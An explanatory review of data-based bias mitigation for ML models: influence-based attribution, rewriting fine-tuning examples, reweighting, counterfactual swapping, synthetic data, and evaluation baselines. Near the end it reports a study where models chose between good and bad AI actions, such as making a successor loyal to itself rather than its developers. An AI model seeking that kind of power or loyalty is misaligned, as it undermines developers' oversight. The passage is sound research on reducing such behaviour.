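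Scoring training data takes less computing time than one might expect. Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-weight model took 145 hours on one high-end chip, but using a smaller model and other shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours with similar results. At that rate, a developer with a thousand such chips could score 10 trillion tokens in about three days. It is unknown whether scores from such a small model would be useful for the largest models.

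### Finding unsafe examples among safe ones

A developer could also use attribution only to find bad examples. Jiao and colleagues tested this by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones, fine-tuning models on the mixture, and using several methods to rank the conversations. They call the task toxicity and bias filtering, but the unsafe conversations were mainly answers to harmful requests, such as advice on spreading denial of the Rwandan genocide.

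A harder version adds safe conversations that resemble the unsafe ones because someone makes a harmful request, but in these the model refuses. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. A score of 1 means every unsafe conversation ranks above every safe one, and a random order would score below 0.01.

| Method | How it ranks conversations | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
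|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Influence function | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| LESS | Similarity of gradients | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Rep-Sim | Similarity of the model's internal features | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Llama Guard | Safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard | Safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The safety classifiers were better in both versions, and the look-alikes hardly affected them. Attribution methods often mistook a refusal for an unsafe answer, presumably because the two share a topic and much of their wording. Developers would want to keep refusals because they teach the model to behave safely. Attribution methods could make a similar mistake with social bias, since an article that debunks a stereotype contains many of the same words as one that promotes it.

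Attribution did better when the researchers deleted the 30 highest-ranked conversations and trained the models again. They counted how often another AI model gave the worst safety rating to a model's answers to harmful requests. On one of the three sets of requests, the rate for an 8-billion-weight model was 86% with all the unsafe conversations included and 62% with none. Deleting the 30 that LESS ranked highest reduced it to 72%, while deleting WildGuard's top 30 left it at 86%.

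Of the four methods compared, LESS produced the lowest rate in all nine combinations of model and request set. This is good evidence that the examples that look worst do not always do the most damage, and that attribution can sometimes identify the ones that do.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. On another set of requests, the similarity of internal features identified the unsafe conversations almost perfectly, yet the rate rose from 60% to 74% after the researchers deleted the top 30 conversations. It is hard to see why deleting unsafe answers would make a model less safe, so much of the rise is probably chance variation between training runs. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five sets of answers, which does not remove this variation. They also did not report what happens when 30 random conversations are deleted, and they ran the retraining test only in the easier version without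 look-alikes.

### Rewriting examples instead of deleting them

In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues tested whether deletion itself was part of the problem in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used influence functions to rank fine-tuning examples by their effect on abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that nobody can answer reliably. In separate experiments, they took examples from either end of the ranking, 2.5% of the data at a time, and deleted them, counted them twice, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. They retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, and compared the results with those for randomly chosen examples.

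If the influence scores were right, deleting the examples that supposedly discouraged abstention should have made the models abstain more often. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Varying how much the examples counted did not produce a steady trend either.

Rewriting the same examples changed how often the model abstained. One example asked whether two pieces of music were similar, and the original answer confidently compared them. The model abstained more often when the researchers replaced answers like this with a statement that it could not give a reliable answer, and less often when they rewrote answers to encourage guessing. These changes were considerably larger than those from rewriting random examples, so the influence scores were useful for choosing which examples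 to rewrite.

Luo and colleagues found much the same when they tested refusal of harmful requests in the largest of the four models. On one set of harmful prompts, the original model had a safety score of 0.792. Deleting the examples that supposedly weakened refusal gave 0.784, and so did deleting those that supposedly strengthened it. Rewriting this second group as refusals raised the score to 0.880. The resulting model also refused more harmless requests, and its score on a test for this fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

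Choosing examples by influence sometimes worked only slightly better than choosing them at random. When the researchers rewrote answers to make the model comply with harmful requests, random examples lowered the safety score to 0.346, and the best influence-selected ones lowered it to 0.334. The difference was larger on other tests.

The researchers ran BBQ, a set of questions that detects stereotypes about social groups, only to check for side effects. The score stayed between 0.328 and 0.371 in every version of the model, compared with 0.368 originally. A small change is expected, because they had not selected or rewritten any examples with bias in mind.

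Whether rewriting would reduce bias probably depends on the kind of bias. Luo and colleagues note that their method suits behaviours with a clear right answer, such as declining an unanswerable question. If a user asks which of two people is the criminal and mentions only their ethnicity, the right answer is that there is no way to know, and a developer could write that answer into the data. But a story about a female nurse contains no error to correct, so a developer would have to decide how many such stories to change.

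### Whether influential examples contain the property in question

The studies above judge attribution by what happens after a developer changes the data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether the examples with high influence scores contain what the model is supposed to have learned from them.

The researchers used grammar and facts because these are easier to isolate than bias. To study reflexive pronouns, for example, they found the training sentences with constructions such as "the boy hurt himself". They trained one model on all the data and another without these sentences. They then took cases that only the first model got right, such as preferring "himself" to "herself" after "the boy", and checked whether the ten most influential training sentences for each case contained the construction. The models were small, used GPT-2's design,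 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

The results varied widely by subject. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the most influential examples contained the construction. For reflexive pronouns, the share was at most 30%, although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35% of the most influential examples mentioned both the place and the country.

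Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with male words. For facts, though, 22% of the most influential sentences in one model were less helpful fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to a scoring adjustment that favours very short texts.

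If bias works in the same way, many of the examples behind a biased answer will not look biased. The newspaper articles fit this pattern, since obituaries strengthened a stereotype without stating it. The results would also be hard to check by reading, because a reviewer who sees a harmless-looking sentence near the top of the list cannot easily tell whether it contributed indirectly to the biased answer or the method ranked it there by mistake.

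In the same study, the scores for reflexive pronouns were useful only when the researchers subtracted a training sentence's influence on the wrong version of a test sentence from its influence on the right version. Bias can often be measured with a similar pair of sentences. A developer can look for training examples that make "the engineer said that he" more likely relative to "the engineer said that she", instead of all examples that make the first sentence more likely.

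### Why deletion often has little effect

One likely reason is redundancy. If a corpus links nurses to women in 100,000 sentences, deleting the 1,000 most influential still leaves 99,000. In an experiment with facts, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every Wikipedia sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. The new model lost 261 (about 40%) of the roughly 660 facts that the original model had learned from Wikipedia and kept the rest. They may have missed some supporting sentences, but a developer looking for sources of bias would miss some too.

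Redundancy was less of a problem for D3M, which deleted about a fifth of a closed set of photographs and then trained a new network on the rest. Luo and colleagues deleted only 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, and their models had already been pretrained. Rewriting examples may have had much more effect than deleting them because a rewritten example can counteract what a model learned in pretraining, which deleting fine-tuning examples cannot remove.

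Influence functions score examples one at a time, and developers then add up the scores as if each example acted alone. This sum can understate the effect of deleting a group of examples. If a corpus contains two copies of the same passage, for example, deleting one may change very little because the model can learn the same thing from the other, but deleting both may change a lot.

Training also involves chance, because the starting weights and often the order of the data are random. Brunet and colleagues trained embeddings repeatedly on the same Wikipedia articles and got bias scores averaging 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.15, while the effect of a typical article was close to zero. The effect of a single example, which some methods try to predict, is therefore hard to observe.

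The remaining problem is approximation error. The influence formula describes a tiny change in an example's weight, in a model trained to the lowest possible loss. Deleting an example is a larger change, and developers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches that point. The usual adjustments that make the formula work anyway also change what it measures, and for large models researchers have to approximate H as well. Even for the word embeddings, where the predictions were very accurate, they understated the effect of deletions large enough to reverse the bias.

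Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. Luo and colleagues found that examples with little effect when deleted had large effects when rewritten, which suggests that poor selection is not the whole explanation. Developers who still want to try deletion can follow the experiment on newspaper articles, in which the researchers trained several times for each deletion and compared the chosen articles with random sets. Both steps are needed to tell whether the scores did better than chance.

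## Rebalancing with weights, swapped examples and synthetic data

Deleting examples cannot fill gaps in a dataset, and it often has little effect on the trained model. Developers can instead give some examples more weight, add copies of examples with the group changed, or generate new examples for groups that rarely appear. Researchers designed reweighting, the simplest of these methods, for tabular data.

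### Giving each record a weight

Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, compare how common each combination of group and label is with how common it would be if the two were unrelated. The ratio is the weight:

$$w(g, y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g, y)}$$

P(g) is the share of records from group g, P(y) is the share with label y, and P(g, y) is the share with both. A combination that is rarer than expected gets a weight above 1.

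Suppose a company has records of 100 past applicants. It hired 36 of the 60 men (60%) and 12 of the 40 women (30%), or 48% of all applicants. If sex had no link to hiring, hired women would make up 0.4 × 0.48, or 19.2%, of the records. They make up only 12%, so each hired woman's record gets a weight of 19.2/12, or 1.6.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 36 | 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.80 | 28.8 |
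| Men not hired | 24 | 0.6 × 0.52 / 0.24 = 1.30 | 31.2 |
| Women hired | 12 | 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 1.60 | 19.2 |
| Women not hired | 28 | 0.4 × 0.52 / 0.28 = 0.74 | 20.8 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 48% for both men (28.8 out of 60) and women (19.2 out of 40). During training, the algorithm multiplies the error on each record by the record's weight, so a mistake about a hired woman counts twice as much as a mistake about a hired man. The records stay the same, and nobody has to decide which of the company's past decisions were unfair. OpenAI used weights for DALL·E 2 more narrowly, only to restore the proportions that existed before filtering.

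### Duplicating, deleting and relabelling records

When a training algorithm cannot use weights, a developer can get almost the same balance by deleting and duplicating records. In the example, this means deleting the records of seven hired men and seven rejected women, and duplicating those of seven rejected men and seven hired women. The dataset still has 100 records, and the hiring rates are now 48.3% for men and 47.5% for women.

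Deleting records loses real information. Duplicating them adds no information, and a model may memorise a record that appears several times. Weighting keeps every record but doesn't add information either. If twelve hired women are weighted to count as nineteen, the data still describes only twelve people.

To choose the records more carefully, Kamiran and Calders also trained a model to rank people by how likely they were to get the favourable label, then deleted and duplicated the records closest to the cut-off. They reasoned that discrimination is most likely to have decided borderline cases. They also tried relabelling borderline records, which in this example would mean marking about seven rejected women as hired and about seven hired men as rejected.

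Researchers tested these methods on US census records of 48,842 people, using models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the data, the share of men with high incomes was 19.5 percentage points higher than the share of women. In the predictions of a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions, the gap was 16.5 points. Deleting the column for sex left a gap of 16.7 points, because other columns gave the same information indirectly, including one that listed people as "husband" or "wife".

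Resampling the borderline records reduced the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Ordinary reweighting also narrowed the gap, but with a worse trade-off with accuracy than resampling or relabelling borderline records.

Equalising hiring rates unavoidably loses some accuracy if accuracy means agreement with past decisions. A model that reproduced all 100 of the company's decisions would have to change about seven women's results to "hired" and about seven men's to "not hired" to equalise the rates without hiring more people, which would lower its accuracy from 100% to about 86%. But if the company had been unfair to those seven women, rebalancing is meant to change those decisions. Kamiran and Calders accept that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process.

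### When a difference between groups is relevant

Equal rates are a sensible target if the difference in the data comes from unfair treatment. If the difference comes from something that should affect the decision, the weights can introduce bias.

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the example of an imaginary university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Medicine accepts 20% of applicants of each sex, and computer science accepts 40%. But 80% of the women apply for medicine and 80% of the men for computer science, so the university accepts 36% of the men and 24% of the women.

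Applying the reweighting formula to these records raises the women's overall rate to 30% and lowers the men's to the same level. The table shows the effect within each course.

| Course | Women, original | Men, original | Women, weighted | Men, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 20% | 20% | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| Computer science | 40% | 40% | 47.5% | 33.7% |

The original decisions were even-handed, but the weighted data favours women in both courses. The example resembles 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied, although a comparison by department showed a small bias in favour of women.

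Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore make the correction separately within each course. In a second version of the example, the university favours men by ten percentage points in both courses, and accepts 41% of men and 19% of women overall. Of the 22-point gap, 12 points come from the choice of course and 10 from discrimination, and only the part from discrimination needs correcting.

This method requires someone to decide which differences are legitimate, and Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that to the law or to experts in the field. The decision can be contentious. For example, a university that accepts choice of course as an explanation ignores the possibility that stereotypes influenced the choice.

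In medicine, equal rates can be wrong. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, and a model trained on records with equalised rates would underestimate the risk for women and overestimate it for men. Kamiran and Calders also acknowledge that demanding no difference is often too strict. For example, a car insurer that considers past accidents could reasonably reject more men than women.

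### Swapping the group in a sentence

Reweighting requires a record of each person's group, and text seldom comes with one. For text, researchers often use counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of documents with the group changed. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced the method for gender. The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Make a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen".
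2. Copy each document and replace every listed word with its partner.
3. If the original has a label, give the copy the same one.
4. Train the model on the originals and the copies together.

If a corpus links kitchens mostly to women, gender-swapped copies link them equally often to men, so a model trained on both is less likely to associate kitchens with either gender. Swapping works better for some sentences than others.

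| Original | After swapping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The woman cleaned the kitchen. | The man cleaned the kitchen. | Works |
| Her teacher was proud of her. | His teacher was proud of him. | Works if the program can tell the two uses of "her" apart |
| Tom said he was late. | Tom said she was late. | The name and pronoun no longer match |
| Elizabeth was queen when she died. | Elizabeth was king when he died. | False |
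| She is pregnant. | He is pregnant. | Usually false |

How often swapping introduces errors depends on the text and the program. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports errors in 22 of 500 swapped sentences that were checked (4.4%). Most were mismatched names and pronouns, as in a baseball report that referred to the pitcher Onelki Garcia as "she".

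*Counter-GAP* (2023) describes a bias test built from swapped sentences. It treats a swap as invalid if the new sentence contradicts common knowledge, for instance by changing the sex of a historical figure, or if the meaning changes enough to alter the correct answer to the test question. Both rules would be useful for training data too, since a model can learn false facts from false sentences.

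One way to avoid such errors is to leave a gendered word unchanged when it refers to a named person, so Queen Elizabeth stays a queen. But Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that this can make the bias worse. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and refers to him as "he", the program copies the text unchanged, and the corpus then links "he" with executives twice as often.

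Their solution was to swap names as well. They paired the 2,500 most common male names in US records with the 2,500 most common female names, matching names that were similarly popular and similarly specific to one sex. Both criteria matter. For example, if a program replaced every James with the much rarer Sybil, "Sybil" would appear mainly in contexts that used to be male and carry the old stereotype.

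Hall Maudslay and colleagues also proposed making the swaps in only a random half of the documents, which avoids doubling the corpus. Doubling it makes the text statistically odd, because nearly every word then appears an even number of times.

The researchers tested the methods on word embeddings, using the same kind of science-and-arts test as Brunet and colleagues, where 0 is neutral. On a news corpus, ordinary swapping reduced the score from 1.50 to 1.05, and swapping names as well reduced it to 0.34. The methods worked much less well on Wikipedia, where the score rose from 1.51 to 1.66 after ordinary swapping and to 1.54 after swapping names too. Changing half of the documents, names included, reduced it only to 1.37.

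Swapping is harder in languages such as Spanish, where adjectives and many nouns agree with a person's sex. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) describes an attempt to produce the swapped sentences by machine translation. The translations were not good enough, apparently because the translation systems had the same gender bias the researchers were trying to remove. Even in English, as *FairFlow* (2024) notes, swapping words from a list ignores context and tends to produce ungrammatical text. *FairFlow* proposes a model that generates the swapped version without a word list.

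Religion and nationality are even harder to swap, because much of the surrounding text may depend on them. A sentence about a Christian going to church at Easter makes little sense if "Christian" is replaced with "Muslim".

### Choosing and improving the copies

Many swapped copies add only training time, as when a sentence mentions nobody's sex and its copy is identical to the original. In *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (2023), Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues tried to keep only the copies that would make a model fairer. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect sexist or toxic comments in three datasets. Such a model should classify a comment the same way whether it refers to a man or a woman.

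After one pass through the training data, the researchers compared the model's output for each comment with its output for a version with the gendered words swapped. A large difference suggests that the model relies on those words, so training it on both versions with the same label should reduce that reliance. On this comparison, the comment "okay king of the Wikipedia Nazis" scored 0.36, while a complaint about a television show scored 0 because it contained no gendered words.

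The researchers then combined the highest-scoring copies with a random selection of the originals. Pruning the originals mattered because some reinforced stereotypes. The pruned dataset was at most half the size of the fully augmented one, yet it produced fairer models on all three datasets by all three fairness measures. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, fell by no more than 3% compared with the original models.

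These gains were small in absolute terms because the original models already scored above 0.95 on one of the fairness measures, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also tried many mixtures of originals and copies and reported the best, which gave their method an advantage over full augmentation. Random pruning had the same advantage but did worse, so the scores probably helped.

Fine-tuning on crudely swapped sentences can damage a model's general language ability, so later work has tried to make the swapped copies more natural. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped the gendered words in a corpus of news commentary and had a larger model, with 8 billion weights, rewrite each sentence with more context. They discarded the 30% of rewritten sentences that were most ambiguous to the small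 model they were debiasing, then fine-tuned that model on the rest.

They did this for five small models, and the table gives results for two of them. The stereotype score is the percentage of test items for which a model prefers a stereotyped phrase to one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50 is neutral. The language score is the percentage for which it prefers a meaningful phrase to a meaningless one.

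| Model | Fine-tuning data | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT | Swapped sentences | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT | Swapped and rewritten | 57.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2 | Swapped sentences | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 | Swapped and rewritten | 56.1 | 75.3 |

Rewriting preserved most of the language ability that ordinary swapping destroyed, but it reduced bias only a little. BERT started 10 points from neutral and was still almost 8 points away after fine-tuning on the rewritten sentences. On practical tasks, including one involving people's biographies, the rewritten sentences mostly reduced bias in BERT and GPT-2 about as much as ordinary swaps did. Parihar and colleagues considered only men and women, and they acknowledge that running a large model to rewrite the data adds to the cost.

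### Generating examples for missing groups

Swapping can only alter records that are already in the data. If a medical dataset contains hardly any elderly women with a certain disease, changing "he" to "she" in the men's records would produce records of women with men's symptoms. A developer who cannot collect more records can try to generate them.

Developers can create synthetic examples by prompting, which means showing a language model a few real examples and asking for more about one group. They can also use conditional generation, which means training a generator on real records along with each person's group and label, then requesting records with a chosen combination, such as women with a positive diagnosis.

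The developer should check synthetic examples before using them. A program can reject impossible records, such as a five-year-old with a doctorate, and experts or another model can check whether each label fits its example. The final test should use only real data, because a model that does well on synthetic examples may just have learned patterns specific to the generator.

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) works out mathematically when adding synthetic records should make a model fairer. The simplest plan is to add records until every combination of group and label is as large as the largest one. In the hiring example, the largest is hired men, with 36 records, so the developer would add synthetic records for 12 rejected men, 24 hired women and 8 rejected women.

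Under certain conditions, this plan reduces the gap in true positive rates, which here are the shares of deserving candidates that the model picks. As the real dataset grows and the generator becomes more accurate, the result approaches what perfectly balanced real data would achieve. The hiring example is far from meeting those conditions, since the generator would have to produce 24 hired women from the records of 12.

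The analysis also shows when adding records from a small group should matter. Suppose a symptom indicates heart disease more often in women than in men, and most records are men's. A single model for both sexes will underestimate the risk for women who have the symptom, and adding women's records can correct this. If the symptom indicated heart disease equally often in both sexes, the extra records would change little, at least in a large dataset.

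Ma and colleagues don't recommend exact balance in every case, because it may reduce accuracy too much. They propose trying different amounts of synthetic data for each combination, then using real records to choose the amounts that give the smallest gap while keeping accuracy above a set level. They report that simulations and an application to real data support the theory.

Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *FairCauseSyn*, used a language model to help generate tabular health data. They measured causal fairness, which considers both whether outcomes differ and how a trait such as race leads to the difference. On these measures, the synthetic data deviated from the real data by less than 10%. Because it matches the real data this closely, it also preserves any unfairness in the original.

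The synthetic data reduced bias related to the sensitive trait by 70% compared with real data. The researchers measured this with prediction methods that were themselves designed for causal fairness, so the synthetic data may not have the same effect with an ordinary model.

A similar approach works with text. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, Nallapuneni (2025) had a language model write examples for under-represented groups without changing their labels, then trained a classifier on the enlarged dataset. Nallapuneni reports smaller gaps between groups and high overall accuracy.

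### How synthetic data can spread bias

A model that generates synthetic data has its own biases. When ChatGPT wrote résumés, for instance, it portrayed women as younger than men on average. A company that used such résumés to add women to its hiring data would improve the gender balance but also introduce a false age difference.

The examples in the prompt are another source of bias in synthetic data. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) tested four open language models on income, criminal justice and health records. They put 20 to 100 example records in each prompt, altered some of them to create a known skew between groups, and had the models generate 5,000 new records for each setting. The models reproduced the skew, and even mild skews in the prompt distorted the generated data as a whole.

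A prompt holds so few records that it can be skewed by accident. When Recasens and colleagues drew random sets of 80 unaltered records from the income data, the gap between two groups' rates of high income mostly fell between 4 and 37 percentage points. A developer who used one such set for every prompt could exaggerate or nearly erase the real gap without noticing. Changing the examples regularly would reduce this risk. The researchers also tried balancing the examples and instructing the model to be fair. These steps helped, but none controlled every measure of fairness without making the data less useful.

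Synthetic data can also lose variety when developers train each new generator on the output of the previous one, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose 1% of the people in a dataset use wheelchairs, and each generator is trained on 100 examples. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including no wheelchair users. A generator trained on such a sample is unlikely to produce any, and if it produces none, the next generator has no examples of them to learn from.

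Real generators learn from far more than 100 examples, but large datasets also contain many rare combinations of traits, such as elderly Sikh women who use wheelchairs. Developers are usually trying to add these people. A sensible precaution is to keep the original data in every round and add the synthetic data to it.

In August 2026, Cho, Kim and colleagues reported in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that synthetic text can look harmless, pass safety filters and still make a model more biased. They found this effect in three families of open models. Developers therefore need to know which model produced their synthetic data, and to test the trained model for bias as well as inspect the text. Cho and colleagues also found that a statistical screening method could detect some of the contaminated data.

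### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

A developer with limited time may have to choose between removing bad examples and adding good ones. One of the most direct comparisons of the two concerns text about AI rather than social groups. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models behave worse because their training data contains so many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

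The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, which was about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other text. Two more were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behaved well in difficult situations, and the other's described systems that behaved badly.

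The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad action to choose from. In one, an AI system could make its successor loyal either to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
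| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |

Adding good examples helped much more than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. The advantage remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

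The researchers had written the synthetic documents around the article questions, which gave the added examples an advantage on those questions. But the result was much the same on the textbook questions, for which they had written no documents. The blocklist is a more serious problem for the comparison, because it removed good and neutral text about AI along with the bad. Removing only the harmful descriptions might have worked better.

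It is uncertain how far this applies to social bias. Tice and colleagues could show a model how they wanted an AI assistant to behave, and they then tested it in that role. A similar approach could work for social biases where there is a clear right answer, and Luo and colleagues' method of rewriting answers would suit those same biases.

Correcting a stereotype that consists of word frequencies would probably require far more new text. If 90,000 sentences in a corpus refer to a nurse as "she" and 10,000 as "he", adding 1,000 sentences about male nurses reduces the female share only from 90% to 89%. Making the shares equal would require 80,000 new sentences for this one occupation.

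## Whether cleaner data produces a less biased model

Filtering, reweighting and swapping can all make a corpus look more balanced. To find out whether they also make a model less biased, researchers have to compare a model trained on the edited text with one trained on the original. Görge and colleagues did this for gender in work from December 2025. They corrected a corpus with the tools they had built to audit it, then fine-tuned three language models on the result.

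### Correcting the corpus

The researchers first ran their stereotype detector on the corpus of 50 million tokens and deleted the sentences that scored above a cut-off. For gender, this removed 13,452 sentences, fewer than 3% of those that mention men or women. The detector often flagged harmless sentences, but the researchers accepted this because they did not expect removing too many sentences to interfere with reducing bias.

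They then compared two ways of swapping words to even out the groups. The basic method picks random sentences that mention the larger group and rewrites them in place, changing "he" to "she", for example. The careful method skips sentences that look political or historical, and makes only about as many swaps as balance requires. A language model chooses most of the replacement words and checks the new sentences for grammatical and factual errors.

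The table gives the representation score, which is 0 when all groups have equal shares. One person also checked samples of 100 sentences to see whether each method had made the right decision.

| Characteristic | Method | Sentences changed | Score before | Score after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Basic | 190,000 | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender | Careful | 80,000 | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
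| Age | Basic | 18,000 | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Age | Careful | 1,300 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Basic | 6,100 | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion | Careful | 1,200 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

The 77% is the share of decisions that were correct, which can include leaving a sentence alone, so the share of swapped sentences that were free of errors could be lower.

For gender, the careful method got closer to balance with fewer than half as many swaps, probably because the basic method overcorrected. Turning 178,391 male mentions into female ones would have made the shares equal, but the basic method changed 189,667 sentences, many of which mention more than one person. These counts imply that women ended up with about 62% of the mentions, reversing the original skew. The score does not show this reversal because it does not depend on the direction of a skew.

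For age and religion, the careful method made so few swaps that the scores hardly changed. Writers use "he" or "she" in sentences about almost anything, but they seldom mention someone's religion unless it matters to the subject. A developer who wants balance on religion therefore has to accept many false or unnatural sentences, and even the careful method was wrong more often than right.

### The baseline that changes the result

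For the model test, Görge and colleagues used only the gender data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have roughly 0.6, 1 and 8 billion weights. The method, called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. The researchers compared the results with three baselines:

- the pretrained model without any fine-tuning
- the same model fine-tuned on a similar amount of the original, unedited text
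- the same model fine-tuned on a version of the corpus that other researchers had made gender-neutral, for example by changing "he" to "they"

The baseline with unedited text matters because fine-tuning changes a model whatever the text contains. A model that has just read a lot of news and Wikipedia may produce fewer insults simply because such text contains few. If B is a model's score on a bias test, the total change has two parts:

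$$B_{\text{edited}} - B_{\text{pretrained}} = (B_{\text{original}} - B_{\text{pretrained}}) + (B_{\text{edited}} - B_{\text{original}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning and the second is the effect of editing the data. Several earlier studies compared their debiased model only with the pretrained one, so they measured the sum of the two effects.

CrowS-Pairs, a common bias test, shows how misleading the combined effect of fine-tuning and data editing can be. The test consists of pairs of sentences, and the score is the percentage of pairs for which a model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 is neutral. The 8-billion-weight model scored 64.1 before fine-tuning and 62.5 after fine-tuning on the carefully edited text, an apparent improvement of 1.6 points. But fine-tuning on the unedited text lowered the score by 3.8 points, to 60.3, so editing the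 text made the result 2.2 points worse.

The table gives the same model's results on four bias tests and on HellaSwag, a test of general ability in which a model picks the sensible ending to a short description. RedditBias uses comments from Reddit, BBQ uses questions about people, and HONEST counts hurtful completions. The best score on all three is 0.

| Fine-tuning data | CrowS-Pairs | RedditBias | BBQ | HONEST | HellaSwag |
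|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | −4.75 | 0.112 | 0.147 | 60.0% |
| Original text | 60.3 | −1.16 | 0.016 | 0.124 | 53.6% |
| Gender-neutral text | 64.1 | −1.47 | 0.155 | 0.146 | 54.9% |
| Basic swaps | 63.1 | −1.41 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 54.0% |
| Careful swaps | 62.5 | −1.55 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 54.6% |

The model trained on the carefully edited text seems less biased than the pretrained model on all four tests, but it did worse than the model trained on the original text on three of them and only very slightly better on the fourth. Across all three models, the carefully edited text produced better results than the original in only 4 of 12 comparisons. The researchers trained each version once, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, but there is no sign here that careful editing generally reduces bias.

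Fine-tuning on this corpus also lowered the larger models' HellaSwag scores, and editing the corpus did not lower them further. The 8-billion-weight model lost 6.4 percentage points after training on the unedited text and slightly less after training on the edited versions. The 1-billion-weight model lost about three points with every version, and the smallest model lost almost nothing. Görge and colleagues present the drop as an example of the trade-off between reducing bias and preserving performance, but the right baseline for measuring that trade-off is the same model trained on unedited text.

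### Overcorrection on occupations

The researchers also wrote a simpler test, closer to what they had changed in the data. Each model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a" 100 times for each of 20 occupations, half stereotypically female and half stereotypically male. The table shows what share of the gendered words in the 8-billion-weight model's completions were female, calculated from the published scores.

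| Fine-tuning data | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 50 points |
| Original text | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Gender-neutral text | 55% | 23% | 32 points |
| Basic swaps | 85% | 64% | 21 points |
| Careful swaps | 74% | 47% | 27 points |

The careful swaps brought completions for male jobs close to an even split, but made completions for female jobs more female than the original text did. This happened in all three models, probably because the researchers swapped only from male to female. A sentence about an engineer changed from "he" to "she", while a sentence about a nurse kept its "she", so the models were trained on text with more women in every kind of job.

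The last column is a better measure of the stereotype, because it shows how much the model's choice depends on the job. Compared with the original text, careful swaps narrowed the difference from 40 to 27 points in this model, from 53 to 36 in the 1-billion-weight model and from 55 to 30 in the smallest. Part of the smallest model's drop is artificial, because its completions for female jobs were already 95% female and could hardly go higher. Still, the difference narrowed in all three models, which suggests that editing the data weakened the link between occupation and sex, an effect that the standard tests largely missed.

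### Changing the data before pretraining

Pretraining on edited text is a more direct test than fine-tuning, but it costs too much for most researchers to do with large models. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, reduced the cost by using a small model similar to BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They trained it on a corpus of 100 million words that includes children's books, subtitles, speech to children and Wikipedia. A training run took about 30 hours of computing on one chip, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

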